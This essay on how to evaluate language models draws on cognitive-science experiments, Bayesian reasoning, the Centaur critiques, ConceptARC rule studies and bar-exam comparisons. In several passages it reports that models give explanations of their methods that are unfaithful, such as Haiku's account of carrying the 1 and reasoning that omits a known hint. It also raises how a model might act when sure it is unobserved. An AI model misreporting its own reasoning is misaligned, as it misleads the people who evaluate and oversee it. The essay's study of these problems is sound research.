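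Intentions raise a similar difficulty. Researchers who traced how Claude writes a rhyming couplet found that features for possible final words are active before the model reaches the end of the line. In one case, "cat" still influenced the line even though the model had settled on "hat". Williams counted this as evidence against treating such features as intentions, because an intention is supposed to settle the matter. Friedman and Duede point out that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves them a good plan B. The same measurement is therefore consistent with a model that hasn't committed to "hat" and with one that has committed to it while keeping a backup. An evaluator might learn more by inserting words halfway through the line that rule out "hat" and checking whether the model moves smoothly to "cat".

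Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour in many settings. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They also want severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it:

P(pass the test | hypothesis is false) ≈ 0

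Asking a model once whether it believes something is not a severe test of belief, because a model that merely accepted the claim could say yes too.

In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about the subject. When the researchers repeated the questions, both the opinions and the choices had shifted, which matters to anyone who relies on a system over a long conversation.

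As Friedman and Duede say, the finding holds whether or not models have beliefs, so it doesn't answer the question the probes were meant to answer. Their objection to internal methods is also narrower than it first appears. A researcher could record activations while varying the stakes and see whether a supposed belief stays the same. They allow for this when they call the present techniques inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily". They have a good case against attributing mental states based on a narrow set of prompts, but a weaker one against using internals at all.

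### What psychologists learned from response times

Konigsberg thinks AI evaluation needs the change psychology went through in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson announced that psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour and leave mental states out of it. His followers, the behaviourists, dominated the field in America for about four decades. They designed precise, repeatable experiments and found regular relations between stimuli and the responses of animals and people.

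Behaviourists had much more trouble explaining planning and language. Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that a musical phrase or a sentence cannot be a chain in which each response triggers the next, because people plan the later parts before they produce the earlier ones. Chomsky pointed out in 1959 that children constantly say and understand sentences they have never heard before. To explain these abilities, psychologists began to propose internal representations and computations and to work out what each proposal predicted. Historians call this the cognitive revolution.

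Konigsberg's main example is an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional shapes made of blocks and asked whether the two shapes were the same. Some pairs showed the same shape from different angles, while in others one shape was the mirror image of the other.

The more the two views differed in angle, the longer people took to answer. The relation was a straight line, with about one more second for every 60 degrees. If θ is the angle in degrees and *a* is the time that everything else takes, such as looking at the drawings and responding, then

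response time ≈ *a* + θ/60 seconds

Comparing views 180 degrees apart therefore took about two seconds longer than comparing views 60 degrees apart. The time increased with the angle at the same rate whether the shape had turned within the plane of the picture or in depth, like a door on its hinges.

If people had been checking lists of features, such as the number of blocks in each arm, the angle should have made no difference. We would expect a straight line if they were turning one shape in their minds at a steady speed until it matched the other. Cooper and Shepard supported this explanation in 1973 by finding that people took an intermediate time to respond when a figure had already been turned part of the way.

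Konigsberg observes that a psychologist who had recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed Shepard and Metzler's discovery. That is true, but response times are also behaviour. Shepard and Metzler worked out a hidden process without examining anyone's brain, by choosing what to vary and what to measure. This history therefore supports moving from outcome scoring to behavioural experiments at least as strongly as it supports examining a system's internals.

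It also shows a limit of such experiments. Psychologists later argued over whether people rotate something like a picture or update something like a description. A description that changed by a few degrees at a time would produce the same straight line. In 1978 John Anderson argued that some theories of internal representation differ in structure but predict exactly the same behaviour, and if he was right, response times can't decide between those theories.

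Response times have no exact equivalent in language models, because a standard transformer runs the same stack of layers for every token, easy or hard. The closest equivalents are the length of a model's written reasoning, or the number of steps Geiping's model takes before the right word becomes its top prediction.

Patterns of error transfer better. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on models that take images as well as text. The models easily found an object that differed from everything around it. When they had to find a combination of features, such as a red square among blue squares and red circles, they got worse as the number of objects increased. They also sometimes gave one object's colour to another. People make the same mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once, so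 Ku and colleagues infer that the models, too, process the objects in parallel and mix up the features they share. The inference is reasonable but less secure than it is for people, since a different system might make the same errors for another reason.

### One miscount at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models, with counting as one example.

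McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, how many letters there were in a list. When the answer was 30 it was right 97 per cent of the time, and when the answer was 29 it was right 17 per cent of the time. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. But at the computational level, training had shaped GPT-4 to predict text, and "30" is the more common number in text. Write *x* for the list as the model registers it and *n* for a possible answer. The ideal prediction then follows Bayes' rule:

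P(*n* given *x*) is proportional to P(*x* given *n*) × P(*n*)

If the model registered the list perfectly, only one *n* would fit and P(*n*), the general frequency of the number, would not matter. Suppose instead that its impression of the list is vague and favours 29 over 30 by only two to one, while "30" is five times as common in text. The odds become 2 to 5, and the model answers "30". (These numbers are invented.)

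That explains why the errors favour common numbers, but not how the model counts. At the algorithmic level, the model might keep a running total and occasionally skip a letter. Its answers would then tend to be too low and get worse with longer lists. Or it might estimate the list's length and choose a likely number nearby. Its errors would then fall on both sides of the correct count and cluster at round numbers. At the implementation level, a researcher could look for activations that rise with each letter and patch them to see whether the count changes.

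Behavioural experimenters and mechanistic researchers can thus both study a system at the algorithmic level, the first by reasoning from its errors and the second from its components. Ku and colleagues place circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, but people usually trace a circuit to learn the algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf would have evaluators judge abilities only at the computational and algorithmic levels. Requiring a brain made of living cells would rule out every machine before any testing.

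### A chip whose workings were known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 chip. Early home computers used this chip, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything. They treated the chip as a brain and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour.

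They knew what a good explanation would look like. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two of its registers (small internal stores). Then it fetches the next one. They tested whether any of the methods would lead a researcher to this description.

First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all the games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. These transistors do simple jobs like helping to add two digits and have no special connection with any game, but a careless researcher might have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

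Neuroscientists also describe neurons by what they respond to. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but they knew that none of the five they gave as examples was directly related to brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were side effects of the computation.

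Other methods did find real features of the chip. One, which tests whether activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A researcher could learn all this without knowing that the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

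Researchers who study neural networks also remove components and relate activity to properties of the input, so the result is a warning to them as well. Jonas and Kording caution that a brain is not a processor and that they tested a naive use of these methods. They also recorded the chip only while the games were starting up. They think removing transistors could have told them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The work on clock addition had that advantage because its network only did addition.

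### Feathers, owls and electric fish

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, another 2017 paper, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, argues more broadly that neuroscientists should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for its neural basis. It borrows a comparison from Marr, who said that trying to understand perception by studying neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying feathers. Someone who had only an ostrich feather would never guess that flight exists. Once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings, we know what to ask about feathers.

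Krakauer and colleagues think more data would not have fixed the microprocessor study. Its "behaviour" was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. Even a complete recording of a real game would have contained countless patterns, with no indication of which ones mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first watch how the figures move, what scores points and how the screen responds to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces each of these.

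Krakauer and colleagues' best evidence is the way barn owls locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds earlier, the detector whose left-hand path takes 100 microseconds longer responds, and its position in the row gives the direction. Researchers later found most of this arrangement in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it without Jeffress's theory of what the brain had to work out.

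Gerbils also locate sounds, but they use a different algorithm and different circuits. Nobody concludes from this that they only appear to locate sounds. Millière and Rathkopf ask evaluators to apply the same reasoning to machines.

Studies of weakly electric fish show that even researchers who take behaviour seriously can miss a mechanism if they use the wrong stimuli. These fish sense objects in the dark by detecting how the objects distort the fish's own electric field. For years, experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish interpret as signals from other fish. Prey distort only a small patch of the field. After tracking fish as they hunted, researchers tried small distortions and discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed. An evaluator who traces a model's circuits only on textbook questions could make the same mistake.

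Krakauer and colleagues also criticise some claims about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another individual do it. Some researchers concluded that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Researchers who name a feature in a language model risk a similar mistake if they rely on the name without testing the model's behaviour.

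The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* reports that neuroscientists began debating the paper immediately, while most psychologists would probably have found its message obvious. Research on language models does not always have to start with behaviour. Researchers did not need a hypothesis about citations to find that Haiku's addition feature was active in them, though they could only make sense of this because they knew what addition is.

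### Where the comparison with people and brains breaks down

Someone with a model's weights can record every activation, copy the model, and change one number and then change it back. No neuroscientist can do these things to a person. This offers a way round Anderson's problem, because two theories that predict the same behaviour may predict different activations, and she can check which activations occur.

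Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a microprocessor, but their analyses did not explain how it processes information. Biologists know every cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Krakauer and colleagues call our understanding of how these produce its behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

With people, on the other hand, we start out knowing a great deal. When someone tells us she is in pain, Konigsberg notes, we also know that she has nerves that carry pain signals, learned the word by being hurt, shares our evolutionary history, and has a body that can be injured. Psychologists rely on such knowledge even when they don't mention it. Shepard and Metzler could expect other people's minds to work much like those of the people they tested, but an evaluator has less reason to expect the next language model to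 work like the last one.

Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, accept that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but add that "we have perfect internal access" to the models. It seems too optimistic to expect this access to make up for the limited evidence, because it gives us a very large set of numbers, and we need other knowledge to say what they represent. Some of that knowledge is better for models than for people because, as Ku and colleagues point out, developers write down the exact objective a model is trained to meet, which nobody can do for a human being.

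Many evaluators can study only behaviour, because the companies behind many leading models do not share the weights or training data. These evaluators can design experiments as careful as Shepard and Metzler's, but they know far less about the system they are testing than Shepard and Metzler knew about their human subjects.

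## How much a right answer reveals about the method behind it

A child who says "dogs" may know the rule for plurals, or may just have heard the word before. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature and told them it was a wug. When she showed them two, they said "wugs". Konigsberg recounts that children as young as four did this reliably, and none could have remembered the plural, because Berko had made up the word.

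Evaluators of language models want to know whether a model has a general method that works on any problem of a certain kind, or whether it matches each question to examples memorized in training. Testing this requires questions unlike any the model has seen, which are hard to find when it was trained on much of the internet. Nobody knows how closely an example must resemble a question before the model can use it.

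### What one answer is worth

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes treating this as a problem in probability. Let G be the hypothesis that the model uses a general method and M the hypothesis that it matches. By Bayes' rule,

odds of G after the result = odds of G before × P(result given G) / P(result given M)

The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio. A right answer supports G only to the extent that it is more probable under G than under M.

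Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be using a general method (hypothesis G) or matching, and she asks it a familiar sort of question. In this invented example, a general method would answer correctly 95 per cent of the time and matching 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a right answer raises the probability of G from 0.50 to 0.51. With thousands of such questions she could tell a score of 95 per cent from a score of 90, but this would help only if she knew in advance which score each method produces.

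She does better with five altered questions, which keep the structure of the familiar ones but change details that the model could have memorised. Say a general method solves 93 per cent of these and matching solves 40 per cent. If the results are independent once we fix the method, five right answers have a likelihood ratio of

(0.93 / 0.40)⁵ ≈ 68

Starting again from even odds, the probability of G is now about 0.99.

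### When the format causes the failure

She would also learn a lot from a wrong answer to one altered question. A general method fails 7 per cent of the time and matching fails 60 per cent, so the ratio is 0.07/0.60, or about 0.12. One failure lowers G from 0.50 to 0.10.

But the model may have failed because of the format of the question. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the format alone makes it fail, whichever method it uses. The evaluator can't tell whether this has happened, so she averages over the two possibilities:

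P(failure given G) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.07 = 0.349

P(failure given M) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

The ratio is now 0.48, and one failure lowers G only to 0.33. A success is as strong evidence as before, because the format problem reduces the chance of success by the same proportion under both hypotheses. Auxiliary factors that can only lower the chance of success therefore weaken the evidence from failures but not from successes. A leaked answer key has the opposite effect, weakening the evidence from successes but not from failures.

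Asking more questions doesn't always help. If the format makes the model fail on some questions at random, five failures in a row lower G to about 0.03. If the format makes it fail on either all five questions or none, five failures leave G at about 0.46, hardly lower than where it started. An evaluator who sees a run of failures should therefore change the format before asking another question.

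### Why it may be harder with machines

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* also argues that behaviour is weaker evidence about language models than about people. Decades of research have narrowed down the strategies people might be using, and psychologists know a good deal about other factors that affect performance, such as attention, motivation and the limits of working memory. Researchers know much less about the strategies language models learn, or about how much a result depends on the prompt's format, how software splits words into tokens, or the training data. The abstract concludes that mechanistic evidence can separate hypotheses that behavioural evidence cannot.

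The prior odds do not appear in the likelihood ratio, so in the simple example an expert and a beginner should both multiply their odds by 68. Ignorance does its damage by making the likelihoods vague and by leaving more hypotheses in play. The effect on the five right answers can be large:

| What the evaluator assumes | Probability of a general method after five right answers |
|---|---|
| Matching solves 40% of altered questions | 0.99 |
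| Matching solves either 10% or 70% of them, and she can't tell which | 0.89 |
| A third method, a shortcut she hasn't blocked, solves 90% of them | 0.54 |

In the middle row, matching still solves 40 per cent of problems on average, but if its true rate is 70 per cent, it will quite often get all five right. The last row starts with a probability of one-third for each method. After the five answers, matching is very unlikely, but the general method and the shortcut are still almost equally likely.

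The abstract is right that background knowledge matters, but its preference for mechanistic evidence needs more support, because interpreting that evidence also takes background knowledge. An evaluator who finds a promising feature inside a model has to ask how often she would find a similar one in a model that used a shortcut, and she may have little idea. Behavioural research can also build up the missing knowledge. Much of what psychologists know about attention and memory came from behavioural experiments.

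Some evidence suggests that capable models are becoming easier to understand from their behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to infer a single hidden belief from a model's answers to questions about probability, then predict its decisions in cases held back from the analysis. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models even when both the subject and the framing of the question changed, but accuracy dropped for weaker models when the setting changed. An evaluator who knows how a strong model answers in one setting may therefore need less information about how it answers in another. This consistency does not by itself show how the model computes its answers.

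### A model of people that did without its instructions

In 2025 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* as a model that predicts human behaviour. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, reports that the model predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Another critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), objects that Binz and colleagues treated this success as a sign that the model works like the human mind.

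Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments to do so well, using the four tasks on which it had matched people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Centaur normally receives the instructions, followed by a record of what the participant saw and chose.

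Liu and Ding changed this input in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, regardless of the rest of the text. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", but the paper uses J.) They gave Centaur a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the choice the person made. A *p* of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a *p* of 0.5 gives 0.69.

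Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch.

The result with the order to output J is weaker evidence than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the record that followed the order came from people who had never received it. A sensible reader who saw the order and then a record of someone pressing various keys would infer that the person was not obeying, and would predict accordingly. Centaur may therefore have been predicting well when it ignored the order, although the same behaviour would be a failure in an assistant.

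The result with only the choices is harder to explain away. If Centaur can beat the specialised models on two tasks without being told what the tasks are, a high score on those tasks is likely whether or not it understands them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Centaur may still use instructions when it has them, since it did significantly better with the original prompts than in any altered condition, though Liu and Ding suggest this may be because the original prompts resemble its training data.

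Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on the 10 per cent of participants they had kept out of training, and on experiments it had not seen. The first test does little to rule out shortcuts, because the new participants did the same tasks and presumably had the same habits. The unseen experiments are better evidence, and Live Science points out that Liu and Ding did not address them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the critique does not refute the wider programme but does enough "to shift the burden of proof". Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions before publication.

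### Adding a sentence that doesn't matter

Liu and Ding removed information, but other researchers have added information that should make no difference. In 2023, for example, Shi and colleagues put irrelevant sentences into school mathematics problems. Konigsberg lists related results. In 2021, Wang and colleagues reworded a set of language-understanding tests to mislead models, and models that had scored above 90 per cent fell nearly to chance. In 2024, Nezhurina and colleagues found that leading models with near-perfect scores on reasoning benchmarks gave confident wrong answers to elementary problems with slightly unfamiliar wording.

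These results show that a model can score highly while using a fragile method. They provide little evidence about current models, because the models tested are now several generations old.

Konigsberg considers the irrelevant-sentence results inconsistent with genuine reasoning, because someone who understands arithmetic isn't confused by a stray sentence. But he gives no figures for people, and teachers who have marked schoolwork may doubt his claim. The size of the drop also matters. If a model falls from 95 to 75 per cent, its new score fits neither of the invented rates from the earlier example, 93 per cent for a general method and 40 per cent for matching. A model that used the general method on about two-thirds of the questions and matching on the rest would score about 75. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes to "Austin" on a single prompt, so there is no reason to expect a model to use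 only one method across a whole test.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

A more direct approach is to ask for the method along with the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

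The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each to state its rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into those the designers had intended, others that fitted the examples, and those that did not fit. Four of the researchers independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

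In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but doesn't depend on position, and it produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the numbers that appeared least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right.

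With text input and Python tools, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, while people who had seen the puzzles as pictures got 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people.

The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those were bad rules, which seems unlikely, the total share of bad rules would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they could not have used them as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score on the text version to humanlike abstraction, and their results do undermine that inference.

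When the models received the puzzles as images, 29.2 per cent of o3's grids were right, but 40.0 per cent of its rules were the intended ones. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, partly because they got its size wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the grids would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on images.

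The researchers also gave the models 48 of the puzzles three times each. Overall scores were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of the cases the researchers could compare. Even a correct account of how a model solved a puzzle may therefore apply only to that attempt.

### Ten grids for each rule

An evaluator can also test a rule by asking the model to apply it to several grids, since a shortcut that works on one will often fail on the next. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, with ten test grids each. The original puzzles had been public since 2023, so recent models might have trained on them.

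Of the models tested with public weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5 per cent of the grids right. But no model solved all ten grids in even 24 per cent of the puzzles. Qwen would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of puzzles if its successes had been spread at random, and in about 63 per cent if it had got either all ten grids or none right in each puzzle. So more than three-fifths of its right answers came from puzzles in which it got at least one other grid wrong.

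Some of those failures may be slips, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Even people who understand long division make mistakes in a page of it. To separate slips from bad rules, an evaluator could check whether the wrong grids are nearly right, or whether they all go wrong when some incidental feature changes. Beger and colleagues' finding about colour numbers suggests testing the second by renumbering the colours and leaving the rest of the puzzle unchanged. They report preliminary signs that models depend on the standard numbering in the original ARC puzzles and their successor, ARC-AGI-2.

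Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and less by the ideas the puzzles were designed around, like "inside and outside". So the models may be generalising, but in a different way from the one the designers intended. The clusters don't show whether the models use this information to solve the puzzles.

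### What a model's explanation is worth

Beger and colleagues' classification is informative only if a model's stated rule is related to how it got its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was not faithful, although the answer was correct and a teacher would have accepted the explanation.

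A model's explanation of how it added two numbers is poor evidence of the method it used. A model that adds by the school method will probably describe the school method, but so will a model that adds in some other way and has learned from textbooks how people explain sums. Since the explanation is likely in both cases, Bayes' rule implies that it should hardly change anyone's estimate of which method the model used.

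An unflattering explanation is stronger evidence of how a model reached its answer, because training favours answers that people like. Few people would like a rule about the second smallest of the rarest colour numbers, so it is hard to see why Claude would have produced that rule if it had picked out the middle colour.

Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether the grids matched the stated rules, and found that they did in over 90 per cent of the cases examined. Matching is weaker than faithfulness, because a model could find the answer first and then compose a rule to fit. But the check included wrong grids, and when a model states a mistaken rule and makes exactly the mistake that the rule implies, it is more likely that the rule helped produce the answer. An evaluator could also use the stated rule to predict the model's answers to new grids. If the predictions succeed where the intended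 rule would give a different answer, she has good evidence about the model's method.

Stated rules of this kind are part of the model's answer. The reasoning that many models write before they answer raises similar doubts. Konigsberg quotes OpenAI's 2025 acknowledgement that such reasoning is "not complete or fully transparent". He also draws on work by Wang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models do better if they write out several lines of reasoning and go with the majority answer. Konigsberg argues that if the written reasoning were faithful, there would be no reason for the answers to differ.

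Different explanations on different attempts don't show that a model has misreported its reasoning. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so the model may take a different route each time and report every one accurately. The older experiments with hints are much better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers knew of an influence on the answer and could see that the model had left it out.

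*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers some support for taking capable models' statements seriously, since their statements about probabilities predicted their decisions. Such statements are therefore useful for forecasting what the models will do, but they can predict a decision without describing the computation that produced it.

### What a series of questions can rule out

All the evidence in these experiments was behavioural, except where Mondorf and colleagues examined the representations. Konigsberg still counts tests with altered questions as "process-level evidence". If he is right about that, his claim that inputs and outputs can never tell two mechanisms apart holds only for scores on a fixed set of questions.

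His set *M*(*o*) contains the mechanisms that could produce a single output. After *n* different questions, the candidates are the mechanisms that could have produced every one of the answers:

*M*(*o*₁) ∩ *M*(*o*₂) ∩ … ∩ *M*(*o*ₙ)

How quickly this set shrinks depends on whether the evaluator picks questions that the remaining candidates would answer differently. (If a mechanism gives its answers partly by chance, a surprising answer makes it less probable without removing it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.)

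One of Konigsberg's own examples shows how well this can work. In 1960 George Sperling flashed twelve letters on a screen for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five of them. Sperling suspected that they had seen all twelve but forgot most of them while reporting the first few. So he sounded a tone after the letters vanished to tell people which row to report. When the tone came at once, they could name nearly every letter in that row. The longer he delayed it, the fewer they could name.

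Sperling varied the timing of a tone and counted the letters people reported. The tone helped most when it came right after the letters disappeared, and its benefit faded within a fraction of a second. If people had no brief visual memory, the tone would not have helped at any delay, and if that memory were permanent, it would have helped equally at every delay. Only a memory that fades within a fraction of a second explains the result.

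Konigsberg is more convincing when he says that evaluators need theories of what goes on inside a system. Sperling knew which delay to vary because he had a hypothesis about a hidden process, which a strict behaviourist would not have allowed. But a hypothesis about the inside of a system doesn't require evidence from the inside. Evaluators need that evidence when the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer to every question evaluators can think to ask, or when the predictions differ only on questions nobody can safely test, such as what a model would do if it were certain that no one was watching.

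## What passing a professional exam shows about a machine

In most of the United States, law graduates must pass the bar exam to practise. Examiners don't reword the questions to check whether a graduate has only memorised the answers, or test whether she can remember what a client told her the day before. They can skip these checks because they know a great deal about the people who take the exam, but they knew very little about what else GPT-4 could do when it passed the same exam in 2023.

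### What examiners can take for granted

Two hundred multiple-choice questions can represent the thousands that examiners might have asked because a human candidate can't memorise an answer to every one. She has to learn the rules and practise applying them, so if she does well on these two hundred, she would probably have done about as well on others. A language model's training data may include more past questions and sample answers than she could read in a lifetime, so for a model this inference needs to be checked for each exam.

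The bar exam also comes after a long training, which Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, put at seven or more years of higher education, including a degree from an accredited law school. During that time, teachers hear candidates argue, mark their essays and can fail them, so the exam is one last check. GPT-4 had learned from text and from people's ratings of its answers, and had not passed a law school's earlier checks.

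Examiners don't test some abilities because they can assume that nearly any adult who has got that far has them. For example, they don't test whether a candidate will notice that a client has left something out, or whether she will make up a court case when she can't find a real one. Katz and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may invent sources, misread facts or fail to follow ethical requirements, and they want people to supervise its work. An evaluator would have to test a model for each of these problems separately.

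Test designers also use people's answers to work out what a score means. To measure personality in English-speaking adults, for example, they write questions, try them on a sample of such adults, see which answers go together, drop the questions that don't work and try again. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the finished test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though there is no pulse to measure.

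It is doubtful that a model has any extraversion for a personality test to measure, but its statement of the rule on expert evidence is either correct or incorrect. Bar examiners can therefore mark a model's answers as they would a person's. They have much weaker grounds for drawing the same conclusions from a model's total score as they would from a person's.

### Equal scores, unequal ability

Before anyone can compare two groups by their test scores, the test needs a property called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues take the definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith. In the notation of probability, where the upright bar means "given", it is

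P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Once we know someone's ability, learning which group she belongs to should not change our prediction of her score. If the groups differ in ability, their average scores will still differ.

Suppose 120 people and 120 language models take the same exam, and we want to know which could advise a client competently. The numbers in this table are invented.

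| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Competent candidates | 90 | 40 |
| Competent candidates who pass | 81 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Incompetent candidates | 30 | 80 |
| Incompetent candidates who pass | 3 (10%) | 48 (60%) |
| All who pass | 84 | 84 |
| Share of those who pass who are competent | 96% | 43% |

Both groups have a pass rate of 70 per cent, but 96 per cent of the people who pass are competent, compared with 43 per cent of the models that pass. Competent candidates in either group have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Invariance fails because incompetent models pass 60 per cent of the time and incompetent people only 10 per cent, as might happen if the models had memorised a lot of law that they couldn't apply. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of competence by 0.90/0.10 = 9 for a person, but only by 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 for a model.

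A test can also be unfair to models. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, which covers the written German medical licensing exam, notes that some questions depended on images, which GPT-4 could not yet process when the researchers tested it. A wrong answer to one of those questions would not show that GPT-4 lacked medical knowledge.

Researchers have looked for invariance mostly in personality tests. They model the answer to question *i* as

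*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, αᵢ is a constant, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. If the best-fitting values of αᵢ or λᵢ differ between people and models, full invariance fails for that question. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality test to three language models. As *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises the results, the models tended to agree with statements and their opposites alike, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the test measures in people.

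The average scores would have hidden this tendency to agree with opposite statements. If a model gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the scoring rule reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3, the middle of the scale. That would look like an ordinary person's score, since people's averages in one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait.

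These findings give reason to check exams for similar problems, but they don't prove that exams fail in the same way, because agreeing with everything earns no marks on a bar exam. To check an exam question for bias, psychologists test whether people from one group get it right more often than people of equal ability from another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the groups must first be matched on ability. For lawyers and language models, that requires a separate measure of legal ability that works for both. Researchers might use the marks lawyers give to real legal work without knowing who or what produced it. They would also need many models, because a single model can't show how scores vary with ability.

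### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essays, and 80 from two practical tasks in which candidates draft documents using a file of facts and a small library of law. States set their own pass marks, from 260 to 273.

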